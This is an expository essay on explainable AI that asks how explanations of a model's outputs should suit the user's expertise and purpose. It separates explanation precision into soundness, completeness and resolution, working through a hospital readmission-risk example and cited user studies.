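# Matching explanations of AI models to the user's expertise and to exploratory or confirmatory analysis

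## Explanations of AI models, their users and their purposes

An explanation of an AI model is information about why the model produced an output or how it works in general. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) trace explainable AI (XAI), the field that studies such explanations, back to the expert systems of early AI research. The field has grown because many later models, especially neural networks, consist of large sets of learned numbers that don't directly show the reason for an output. The designer of an explanation has to decide what it is for and how exact and complete to make it. The right choices may differ between experts and novices, and between people looking for a hypothesis and people testing one.

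Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate, from the record of each patient about to go home, the chance of readmission within 30 days. For one 81-year-old man, the estimate is 34%. Three people ask for an explanation. The clinician who treats him has to decide whether to arrange a home visit. The data scientist who maintains the model has noticed a run of high scores from one ward and wonders whether something has broken. The patient wants to know what the number means for him and whether he can do anything about it.

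### The main kinds of explanation

The clinician will most likely see a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations of medical AI. In 58 of them, the explanation showed the importance of the inputs in some form. SHAP was the most common single method, used in 17 studies.

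SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the model's average output over many patients, say 18%, and brings in the man's own data one input at a time. His three admissions in the past year might raise the figure by 8 points if they come in first, and by 10 if his kidney disease has come in before them. Since the order matters, SHAP averages the change over every possible order. Let N be the set of inputs and v(S) the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are available. The score of input i is then

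$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The scores always add up to the gap between the average and the output. For this man the sum might run: 18, plus 9 for the admissions, plus 6 for kidney disease, plus 4 for age, minus 3 because he lives with his daughter, which makes 34. All of these points describe the model. The nine points for past admissions do not mean that the admissions damaged his health.

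A counterfactual may serve the patient better. It describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, with one admission in the past year, the model would have given 22%. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, connects counterfactuals with people who get an unwelcome result and ask how to get a different one, such as loan applicants after a refusal. The patient is in a similar position, but he cannot undo an admission, so a counterfactual about a missed follow-up appointment would be more useful to him. The clinician might want example cases, which are past patients from the training data whose records resemble his, along with their outcomes.

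The data scientist can learn little about the model from one patient's score. A partial dependence plot gives her a view of the whole model. To draw one, she sets a single input, such as the number of past admissions, to zero for every patient and averages the model's outputs. She repeats this for one admission, two admissions and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. The curve can mislead, because an average can hide opposite effects in two groups of patients. She may also consult the model card, which describes the model's training data, known biases, updates and intended use. If the card shows that the training data ended before the ward changed its admission rules, she has a lead that she could not have got from an attribution for a single patient.

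An explanation of one output is usually called a local explanation, and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour is called a global explanation. The man's SHAP scores and his counterfactual are local, while the partial dependence plot and the model card are global. Example cases can be either. Ma counts cases similar to the one at hand as local, and representative cases that people study before they start work with a system as global. Ma also counts a model's stated probability as a local explanation, while granting that it does not directly explain how or why the model made the prediction. That is a broad use of the term, since the 34% is what all three people in the hospital want explained.

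### Appropriateness as a relation

Each of these explanations could be accurate, but each would still fail to help at least one of the three people. The thesis that accounts for this is that an explanation's appropriateness depends on the user and the purpose as well as on the explanation itself. A user here is someone who receives the explanation and has a task to use it for. On this view, the claim "the SHAP chart is a good explanation" is incomplete without a user and a purpose.

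The thesis requires only that which of two explanations is better can depend on the user or the purpose. The data scientist learns more from the full list of scores than from the sentence about the follow-up appointment, while the patient probably learns more from the sentence. The better explanation can also change for the same user when only her purpose changes. When the data scientist is looking for a fault across the ward, the partial dependence plot is more useful to her than the man's own chart. If his family then complains about his score, she needs his chart.

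Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the philosophy of science to reach a version of the thesis. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal workings. They hold that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative". Explanations are theory-laden because the best one depends on the interpreter's concepts and prior beliefs, and on what kinds of explanation that person finds easy to understand. They are also value-laden because the best one depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to make crude interventions in a network can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no general procedure will find explanations that are optimal for all purposes. They also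 conclude that the right amount of precision, which is roughly how exactly and fully an explanation describes what the model did, depends on the interpreter's goals.

Their argument only partly supports the thesis, because some of the theory in a theory-laden explanation doesn't depend on who reads it. Their worked example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate concepts. Anyone who uses it, whatever they know, assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time and that they combine by simple addition. Similarly, anyone who uses SHAP assumes that an output can sensibly be split into a sum. The rest of the theory consists of the concepts that a particular person starts with, and only this part makes the best explanation differ from one user to the next.

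Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about neural networks as objects of scientific interest, and in a footnote they distinguish this topic from explanations that serve a task such as medical diagnosis. By analogy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reasons seem to apply to medical explanations too, because a clinician also brings concepts to an explanation and wants to do something with it. Testing whether real clinicians and patients differ in the way the thesis predicts would require studies of people.

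An explanation can be wrong even if its value depends partly on the interpreter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness without reference to the interpreter. An explanation is faithful to the extent that each intermediate step it describes matches what the network computes at that step. If a model outputs 34%, an explanation that reaches the same number by a different route fails this standard. The interpreter's concepts and goals then help determine which of the faithful explanations to choose.

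Sheh and Monteath think that even whether an explanation must be true depends on its purpose. When a service robot has surprised its user, they suggest that an explanation the user will more readily accept may be better than the true one, as long as it plausibly accounts for the behaviour. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the actual decision process. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, are stricter and regard an explanation that does not reflect the system's real reasons as possibly worse than none, since it can mislead. The stricter view looks right in the hospital. If the patient is told that the score comes from his age, because that is easy to accept, he has no reason to mention that one of the three admissions on his record belongs to another man with the same name.

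In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, where "meaningful" depends on the observer's task and background knowledge. This definition states the thesis clearly but isn't evidence for it, since a definition settles only how to use a word, and Zhong treats the recipient's actual understanding as an empirical question.

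*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) offers something closer to evidence, with a set-up that resembles the hospital case. The system stores a prediction of diabetes or stroke risk and its SHAP scores in a fixed record, which language models turn into separate texts for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. One model plans the text, a second writes it and a third checks it. The patient's version prioritises readability and a non-alarming tone, while the data scientist's can keep the ranking and relative size of the scores. In one stroke case, the checker sent back a patient's text that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the output towards a negative one.

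Independent judges consistently matched the finished texts to their intended readers. For clinicians and patients, they also preferred these texts to those from all 11 comparison methods, but simpler methods that only named the audience in a single instruction did better for data scientists. The same evidence therefore seems to need different explanations for different readers, although readers may prefer a text without making better decisions with it. All three texts rest on the SHAP scores of one man's case, so no rewording can show the hospital's data scientist whether a whole ward's data has gone wrong.

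### Three kinds of expertise

Advice about "experts" and "novices" is hard to apply unless it specifies the kind of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the model's field, here medicine. Analysis expertise is knowledge of statistics and data analysis. AI expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) distinguish the same three kinds when they sort XAI studies. A novice is then someone who lacks a specified kind of expertise, and most people are novices in at least one.

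The three kinds of knowledge help with different questions about the same chart. A domain expert can judge whether it makes medical sense for kidney disease to count for more than age, or whether "lives with his daughter" is a proxy for something else, such as a reliable supply of meals and medicines. An analysis expert will ask whether about a third of the patients who score 34% come back, and whether the difference between 34% and 30% is large enough to act on. Someone with AI expertise knows that SHAP divides the credit between inputs that carry overlapping information. If a blood test in the record already reflects the kidney disease, the six points for the diagnosis may understate how much the model relies on the condition.

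The treating clinician may have spent thirty years on medical wards but not taken a statistics exam since she was a student. She will spot an absurd attribution faster than anyone else in the building, but she may also read "+9 for admissions" as a finding about what harms patients. It would be a mistake to give her either the explanation written for experts or the one for laypeople, which would cover basics she already knows, such as what kidneys do.

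### Job roles as a stand-in for knowledge

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes problems with sorting users by role, which is convenient because designers usually know a user's job but seldom know what the user knows. One scheme it examines divides people into builders, breakers and consumers of models. Doctors and patients are both consumers, but they differ in medical knowledge and so probably need different explanations. Another scheme has a category for people who act on the output, which also includes both, since the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to follow the prescription. These schemes also present roles as fairly fixed, while a person's needs can change over months of working with the same model.

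They also criticize schemes that place everyone on a single line from novice to expert. In place of both, they propose a grid with three types of knowledge, which are formal (from textbooks and courses), instrumental (from using tools) and personal (from lived experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider social setting. Personal knowledge matters in a hospital, for example, where a patient with no training may be the only one who can tell that an admission on the record is not his.

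The grid puts medicine and much of statistics in the same row. Suresh and colleagues define knowledge of the data domain as what a person needs to collect, organise, analyse and communicate the data, and they give symptoms and treatments as examples of its theory. A senior clinician who cannot read a confidence interval has only part of this knowledge, and the grid has no place to record which part. Analysis expertise therefore needs its own heading.

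Lists of users by role are still in use despite the criticism. The three readers in Musicco and colleagues are a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish people by their competence in AI, but they name the groups by role: data scientists, data analysts and domain experts. They describe domain experts as having a limited technical background. That may be true of most clinicians but not of a nurse with a degree in epidemiology, who would get the simplified explanation from a system built on this list.

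Winikoff and colleagues summarise a transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE that lists end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. They also report an interview study by Hoffman and others that casts doubt on any such list, because participants had distinct roles but took up the viewpoints of other roles at different times.

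It is hard to say how well job titles reflect knowledge in practice, because researchers rarely check. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues applied the grid to the 116 groups of participants in the 82 medical studies they reviewed. For most groups, the original researchers had not stated what the participants knew about machine learning or AI, though some of these participants may have known a lot. Only 9 groups had knowledge of both machine learning or AI and the medical domain. The review does not record knowledge of statistics separately, so it cannot be used to count the clinicians who were analysis novices. Only three of the studies evaluated how people who had lived with a particular condition dealt with explanations.

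Classifying users by role has some advantages. A hospital can look up a job title quickly, but it can't easily test its consultants' knowledge of statistics. More importantly, a role indicates what a person has to do. The IEEE list makes most sense when read this way. For example, an accident investigator needs to reconstruct what happened, regardless of how much they know about neural networks. A role is a poor guide to what someone knows but often a decent guide to their purpose, though that purpose can change from one hour to the next.

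### Purpose apart from expertise

Suresh and colleagues treat a person's needs separately from their expertise, whereas many older schemes inferred purpose from expertise. Suresh and colleagues describe lists in which novices get teaching tools and experts get tools for finding faults or assessing a model's performance. Their own framework has seven objectives that anyone might have, including improving the model, justifying an action to someone else, contesting a decision, and learning about the domain itself. They illustrate the last with a participant in an earlier interview study, who had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance and wanted to use it to find out what makes for good performance.

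That participant was exploring, which means looking through data or a model for hypotheses without having fixed one in advance. Confirmation, by contrast, means testing a hypothesis that someone stated before seeing the evidence used to test it. People also want explanations for other purposes; the patient deciding whether to accept a home visit, for example, is not strictly doing either. But exploration and confirmation can call for different explanation designs, and neither is limited to one class of user. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore treat the choice between them as part of why someone is analysing, separate from who is analysing.

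The hospital clinician can do both exploratory and confirmatory analysis in a single month. She looks through the SHAP charts of forty patients without a particular question and notices that a Friday discharge often adds a few points to the score. This exploration gives her an idea about the model. Later, to confirm it, she writes down that the model gives higher scores to Friday discharges than to otherwise similar Tuesday ones, and asks for a check on patients she has not yet looked at. Her medical knowledge and her weak grasp of statistics are the same both times. The data scientist could go through the same two stages with a quite different mix of knowledge.

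Distinguishing purpose from expertise also matters when interpreting the research. Suppose researchers let data scientists explore a model freely, give nurses a yes-or-no question to answer, and find that the data scientists wanted more detail. Their expertise or the open-ended task might explain the difference. To tell which, the researchers would have to give both tasks to both groups.

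## What it means for an explanation to be precise

If the data scientists in such a study did want more detail, they might want claims that describe the model more accurately, an account of more of its inputs, or finer-grained numbers. People use "precision" for all three, and an explanation can have one without the others.

### Soundness, completeness and resolution

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic. A system of logic is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. By analogy, an explanation is sound to the extent that its statements are true of the model ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it includes what drove the output ("the whole truth"). The paper defines completeness more broadly, as how much of the whole system the explanation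 describes, but the narrower definition is easier to apply to a single patient's score.

Resolution is how fine-grained the explanation is. "High", "about a third" and "0.34" can all describe the same output truthfully, at increasing resolution.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give examples of explanations that lose only soundness or only completeness. Explaining a neural network as a decision tree (a branching series of questions) loses soundness because the network doesn't work that way. Explaining a model with 10,000 inputs by listing the ten most informative ones loses completeness, but everything on the list can still be true.

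Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, draw these distinctions differently. They use "fidelity" for how well the outputs of a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, agree with the original's outputs. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be unsound, for example if it uses the diagnosis of kidney disease where the hospital's model uses creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function.

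*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) distinguishes soundness from completeness but defines completeness as how well an explanation generalises to other cases. By that standard, a list of every factor behind one man's score could be very incomplete, because it might fit nobody else. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) also distinguishes the two and adds "causability", the extent to which an explanation gives a person a causal understanding. Causability depends partly on the person, so it belongs with the effects of an explanation rather than its precision.

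### The 34% in four versions

The percentage points used so far for the 81-year-old's scores were a simplification. Many risk models add up evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and SHAP scores for these models often come in the same unit. Take a version of the hospital's model with four inputs and a baseline of −1.386, which corresponds to a risk of 20%. The man's earlier admissions add 0.60, his creatinine adds 0.25 and his age adds 0.10, while his regular visits to a GP take away 0.23. The contributions sum to +0.72, so

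$$-1.386+0.72=-0.666,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{0.666}}\approx 0.34$$

One way to measure completeness is to ignore the signs and ask what share of the total contribution an explanation covers. The total here is 1.18. Earlier admissions alone cover 51% of it, and admissions and creatinine together cover 72%. The hospital could present the result in at least four ways, all of them sound:

| Version | What the reader gets | Share covered | Resolution |
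|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | "His risk is above average, mainly because of his earlier admissions." | 51% | Direction only |
| Ranked list | Earlier admissions (raise it), creatinine (raises it), GP visits (lower it), age (raises it) | 100% | Order and direction |
| Signed numbers | +0.60, +0.25, −0.23 and +0.10, from a baseline of −1.386 | 100% | Two decimal places |
| Numbers with assumptions | The same numbers, with the comparison group, the unit and the way the method shares out credit | 100% | Two decimal places |

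The ranked list puts creatinine just above GP visits. With the numbers, the reader can also see that the gap between them is only 0.02 and that admissions count for more than twice as much as creatinine. The numbers make the explanation more precise without adding any inputs.

The fourth version adds the conditions under which the third's numbers are true, without adding inputs or decimal places. The +0.60 is relative to the patients who supplied the 20% baseline, and a different comparison group could change it. It is measured in log-odds, so it always multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which takes a patient from 20% to 31%, or from 80% to 88%. Without the unit, a clinician might think the admissions added 60 percentage points. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can also differ when the data and the model stay the same, so the hospital should say whether a second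 run of the method would give a different number, such as 0.57.

The signed numbers also show how each part of precision can change alone. Changing creatinine's score to +0.40 makes the explanation less sound, though it still has four inputs and two decimal places. Deleting age and GP visits makes it less complete, though the remaining scores are as true and fine-grained as before. Replacing the numbers with words such as "raises it a lot" and "lowers it a little" reduces only the resolution.

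In practice the parts affect one another. A vague claim is harder to get wrong than an exact one, so a lower-resolution explanation is more likely to be sound. Leaving out factors can also mislead. A clinician who hears that the score reflects admissions, creatinine and age will probably assume that nothing lowered it. Those three factors cover 81% of the total contribution, more than admissions and creatinine alone. But the three by themselves would give a risk of 39%, while admissions and creatinine would give 37%, which is closer to the real output. The share covered is therefore a rough measure, and an explanation that lists only factors that push the score in one direction should make that clear.

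### Vocabulary and uncertainty

An explanation can be hard to read without being precise. "A multifactorial risk profile" is more technical than "several things raised his score" but no more exact. Plain wording can replace technical wording without any loss of soundness, completeness or resolution. For example, "serum creatinine" and "a blood test of kidney function" refer to the same input, and a contribution of +0.60 in log-odds is the same claim as "multiplies the odds by about 1.8".

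Stated uncertainty is also a separate matter. The 34% is already a measure of uncertainty about whether the man will come back. The margin in "0.60, give or take 0.05" describes how uncertain the method's estimate of the contribution is. This margin is a further claim and can itself be wrong. It also limits how much resolution is useful. If repeated runs give anything from 0.55 to 0.65, the clinician learns nothing from the last digit of 0.603.

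Kulesza and colleagues treated the system's confidence in its output as part of completeness, which makes sense if completeness covers the whole system. Under the narrower definition, it is better to treat confidence separately, because a user may need a warning about the numbers she already has rather than more numbers.

### Precision in the Anchors method

"Precision" has a narrower technical meaning in Anchors, a method that explains an output with an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that is enough to fix the output, so that changes to the other inputs hardly ever matter. Let f be the model, x the case to explain and A the rule, with A(z) equal to 1 when an input z satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The method draws many inputs z from a distribution D of variations on x. Then

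$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same output as x. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The method builds rules one condition at a time and estimates their precision from samples. It prefers the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision, which was 95% in the experiments.

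Anchors requires categories, so suppose the hospital flags every patient above 30%. The rule for the man might be "three or more admissions in the past year and raised creatinine". If 80 of 1,000 sampled patients satisfy the rule and the model flags 77 of those 80, the rule has a coverage of 8% and a precision of 96%.

This rule leaves out age and GP visits, which make up 28% of the total contribution to his score. It also treats slightly raised creatinine like very high creatinine. The method has to cut continuous inputs into bands, which the Alan Turing Institute lists as a limitation because it can lose nuance. A rule can therefore have high Anchors precision and still be incomplete and coarse. Anchors precision is closest to soundness, since it measures how often one particular claim holds, namely that these conditions are enough for the flag. Coverage counts patients rather than reasons,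 so it differs from completeness as defined here, though it is close to what *Explainability Fact Sheets* calls completeness.

A rule can also need so many conditions to be highly precise that it becomes nearly useless. If the hospital moved its cutoff to 33%, the man would be close to the boundary. Without the 0.10 for his age, he would score 32% and lose the flag, so the rule would have to include his age as well. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000 and the rule needs nine conditions. A reader learns little from that rule except that the case is borderline.

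Ribeiro and colleagues also measure "human precision", the share of people's confident predictions about a model that turn out right. The idea comes from *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which defines precision and coverage by how people predict the model. In the 2018 study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted what models would do with new cases. On income data, after one explanation, students shown an anchor made predictions in only 43% of cases but were right every time. Those shown explanations from LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a weighted sum around one case, made predictions in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After two explanations, accuracy was similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME. Stating clearly where the rule applied seems to have made the students more cautious at first, though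 all of them had some AI expertise.

### An early test of soundness and completeness

In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a system that recommended songs. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper sheets that explained the choices, and after every song a researcher asked them why the system had picked it.

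The system found 15 listeners with similar tastes, chose artists from their listening, and used 100 decision trees to choose the songs. Sheets with high soundness showed a sample of these trees, those with medium soundness showed one tree trained to imitate all 100, and those with low soundness showed a tree that used a single feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners. They added the system's confidence at the medium level and a flow chart of the whole process at the highest. Four or five people saw each of four combinations: high on both, medium on both, sound but incomplete, and complete but unsound. The study did not test sheets that were low on both.

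The main outcome was participants' mental models, the internal pictures people use to understand and predict a system. Kulesza and colleagues scored these from 0 to 10 by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the system from the correct ones and scaling the result. People whose sheets were both highly sound and highly complete had three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest sheets to overload people and the medium ones to work best. The complete-but-unsound group had the second-highest average, and the sound-but-incomplete group did badly. People with highly sound sheets also expressed more doubts and questions, an average of 7.0 against 3.3 for the others. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

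However, oversimplifying had drawbacks. The three lowest trust scores all came from the complete-but-unsound group. One participant could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the sheets. This group also doubted that its explanations were complete, although no other group's were more complete, so the false part seems to have reduced trust in the rest. Kulesza and colleagues also report greater mental demand when soundness was very low, yet the same group rated benefit against cost most favourably.

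With so few people in each group, one unusual participant could have changed the order of the averages, and the researchers presented the study as qualitative. The more complete sheets also differed in several ways at once. The flow chart may account for much of the difference in results, since people who used it were more likely to describe the process correctly than people who used any other sheet. The confidence figures probably had very little effect, because only two participants mentioned them. The medium group's result also depends on the scoring, which counted describing a single path through a decision tree as an error, so participants who accurately repeated what their sheet showed could lose marks. They may have fully understood the explanation and believed something false because of it.

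Later writers often repeated the main conclusion without these details. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that completeness was more important than soundness. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also reports that completeness helped, but cites a study of house-price predictions in which longer explanations made a model harder to simulate. Paterakis and colleagues report that the 100 participants in the 2018 paper's own experiments responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. These results qualify the 2013 finding more than they contradict it. More complete explanations are usually longer, but a flow chart can make an explanation much more complete without making it much longer.

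Kulesza and colleagues (2015) advise designers to make explanations both sound and complete without overwhelming the user, and show that the choice of model can make this easier. Their system sorted messages about hockey and baseball by adding up evidence from individual words. It began with only ten words because tests had shown that using up to 50 made it no more accurate. This meant it could show users everything it relied on. Of 77 participants, those who had explanations scored 52% higher on a test of their mental models than those without. This supports giving people sound and complete explanations, but the study didn't vary the two properties separately, so it can't show which matters more. The group with explanations also had a sheet of important words during the test, which may account for some of the gap.

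### Simple and sound, or simple because false

Suppose the hospital wants to print one line under each flagged score. For the 81-year-old, it could print "Your risk is above average, mainly because of your earlier admissions" or "The model flags everyone with three or more admissions". Both lines are short and name the biggest factor. The first leaves a lot out but is true. The second is simple because it describes a rule that the model doesn't have, much like the single-feature tree in the music study. It would still be false even if the rule matched the model's flags for nine patients in ten.

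An explanation that contains a false simplification may still be acceptable, since scientists use such simplifications all the time. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. She contrasts it with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which put too much of the blame on farms because it treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. Sullivan adopts an account of idealization that accepts a distortion if it affects only things that make no difference to what is being explained. One test is to remove the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, in every combination, and see whether the AI model's decision stays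 the same.

We can apply this test to the man's numbers if we assume that each contribution stays the same when others are removed. Both lines treat creatinine, age and GP visits as unimportant. Whichever of these we remove, his risk never falls below 27%, so his admissions are enough to explain why it is above the 20% baseline. If we remove all three, his risk is 31% and he keeps the flag, but if we remove only creatinine, his risk drops to 29% and he loses it. Ignoring creatinine is therefore harmless when explaining why his risk is above average, but a serious error when explaining why the model flagged him.

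Sullivan adds that the audience must know where a simplification departs from the truth. Physicists know this about the gas law, but a patient has no way of knowing that the three-admissions rule is only a rough approximation. The hospital could change the line to "Most patients with three or more admissions get a flag". If that were true, the line would be sound, but it would no longer explain this man's flag.

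*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) is more permissive. It defines a successful explanation as one that leads to a coherent mental model, and treats correctness as useful but not necessary. It also suggests that explanations probably can't be both completely faithful and readable. That is reasonable for 100 decision trees, but it supports false explanations less than it might seem to. The line about the man's earlier admissions is readable because it is incomplete and coarse, without being false. Readability conflicts with truth only when no short account of the relevant behaviour is true.

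Users may not notice which kind of simple explanation they have. The music listeners did become suspicious, but *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that people can accept a misleading explanation without seeing anything wrong. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue, with support from a user study, that deceptive explanations can fool people precisely because they follow good explanation practice. Asking patients whether they like the line would therefore be a poor way to check whether it is sound. *Why do explanations fail?* recommends that developers assess faithfulness first, which they can do without involving users. The hospital's data scientist could run the removal test on each flagged patient before the line is printed, and in this man's case she would see from the 29% that the line should mention creatinine.

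## The argument that experts and novices need different precision

The hospital could print the same line under a flagged score for everyone who reads it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, doubt that one text can suit everybody. They describe a professor of neuroscience who gives a colleague the technical details of a new finding, gives an undergraduate the main points, and tells untrained friends and parents something different again. Few people would object to this. It is harder to say why the professor is right, and whether the reason carries over to explanations of AI models. One way to set out the reasoning is:

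1. An explanation is appropriate if it helps its user do their task well.
2. Experts and novices take in different things from the same explanation.
3. Experts and novices have different things to do with it.
4. So the right precision for an expert differs from the right precision for a novice.

Precision here covers soundness, completeness and resolution. The conclusion that experts and novices need different precision doesn't specify which group needs more. Some of the evidence about what people take in seems to suggest that novices do, although people tend to assume that experts do, as in the professor's case.

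### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the premise about helping with a task into something researchers can measure. They value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the person who receives it. A decision, in their framework, involves a choice of actions, an unknown state of the world, and a payoff for each combination of the two. Let V be the information available before the choice. An ideal decision-maker, who knows how V relates to the state and always picks the best action, earns on average

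$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where a is the action, s the state and u the payoff. The value of the information is the difference between this and what the same decision-maker would earn by treating every case alike.

In the hospital, the action might be a follow-up call a few days after discharge, and the state is whether the patient would come back without one. Suppose a call takes one unit of staff time and saves four units if the patient would have come back. Calling a patient whose risk is p then saves a net 4p − 1 units on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The 81-year-old's risk is 34%, so the hospital should call him, for an average net saving of 0.36 units.

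Guo and colleagues' own medical example is the decision whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease earns 1, one that finds nothing earns 0, and doing no biopsy earns 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that ideal use of each patient's data would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the decision-maker would get without it. This maximum gain doesn't depend on the explanation. If every patient on a ward had a risk far above 25%, the hospital should ring all of them, and no explanation could improve on that.

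They also prove a result that is surprising at first. An explanation such as a SHAP chart is computed from the model's inputs and its output, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing from it. In symbols, with X for the inputs, Ŷ for the output and Z for the explanation,

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal. That includes every clinician, since nobody can work out in her head how thousands of past records bear on the current patient. An ideal reader could ignore extra decimal places without losing anything. So anyone who wants to give novices less precision has to show that real novices misread the extra detail, or spend time and attention on it that they need for something else.

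A bad explanation might improve people's decisions, which is a problem for judging explanations by their effect on decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered according to LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. But random highlighting gives no true information about the model, and few people would call it a good explanation. The premise should therefore be that, among sound explanations, the better one improves decisions more.

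Another difficulty is that some people have no decision to make. The patient may only want to know why his score is high. The framework partly covers these cases, because it can score the accuracy of people's beliefs instead of their actions. It can't cover a patient's wish to be treated with respect, which has no right answer to score against. But the premise is only that an explanation is appropriate *if* it helps with a task, which leaves room for explanations that are worth giving for other reasons.

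The standard is also hard to meet. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. The average effect could be near zero because explanations helped some users and hindered others, as we would expect from the argument about experts and novices, or because they helped hardly anyone.

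### What experts and novices take in

Research on teaching has found an expertise reversal effect, in which a way of presenting material can help novices but be useless or even harmful to people who know the subject, and vice versa. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* takes this definition from the educational psychologist Kalyuga and describes several examples. Readers who knew little about the subject of a text understood it more deeply when it was elaborated, while knowledgeable readers did better with a less elaborated text. Leung, Low and Sweller found that a long verbal explanation of an equation didn't help advanced students, who could follow the equation by itself. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* reports a similar result for animations, where added text helped novices but experts performed better without it.

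*Rethinking pre-training* gives the usual explanation for this effect, which is that people who know a subject have organised their knowledge into schemas that let them process new information efficiently. Detailed guidance repeats what the schemas already supply, and reading it uses up attention. A novice has no schemas yet and needs the guidance to build them. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, describes a recent meta-analysis of the effect that found 60 relevant studies with almost 6,000 participants.

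This supports the claim that experts and novices take in different things, but the experts in these studies did better with less explanation. Applying the results directly to the hospital would mean giving the clinician a much shorter explanation than the patient.

Separating precision from guidance resolves most of the conflict. In the equation study, the text helped students read the equation, which was the exact part, so advanced students got a shorter explanation without losing precision. In the same way, the hospital could give both the statistician and the clinician the figure "+0.60 in log-odds" and add a paragraph for the clinician on what log-odds are.

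Findings from classrooms may not apply in hospitals. The teaching studies mostly measured learning, and students expect to work through difficult material to master it, whereas a clinician with twelve discharges to arrange wants to finish them. The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. *The influence of the order and congruency* points out that the original theory is only that redundancy depends on how much information the material contains relative to what the learner already knows. Phillips and colleagues also note that what people find meaningful shifts as they gain experience with a system, so the paragraph on log-odds that helps the clinician with her first chart will probably be in her way by the fortieth.

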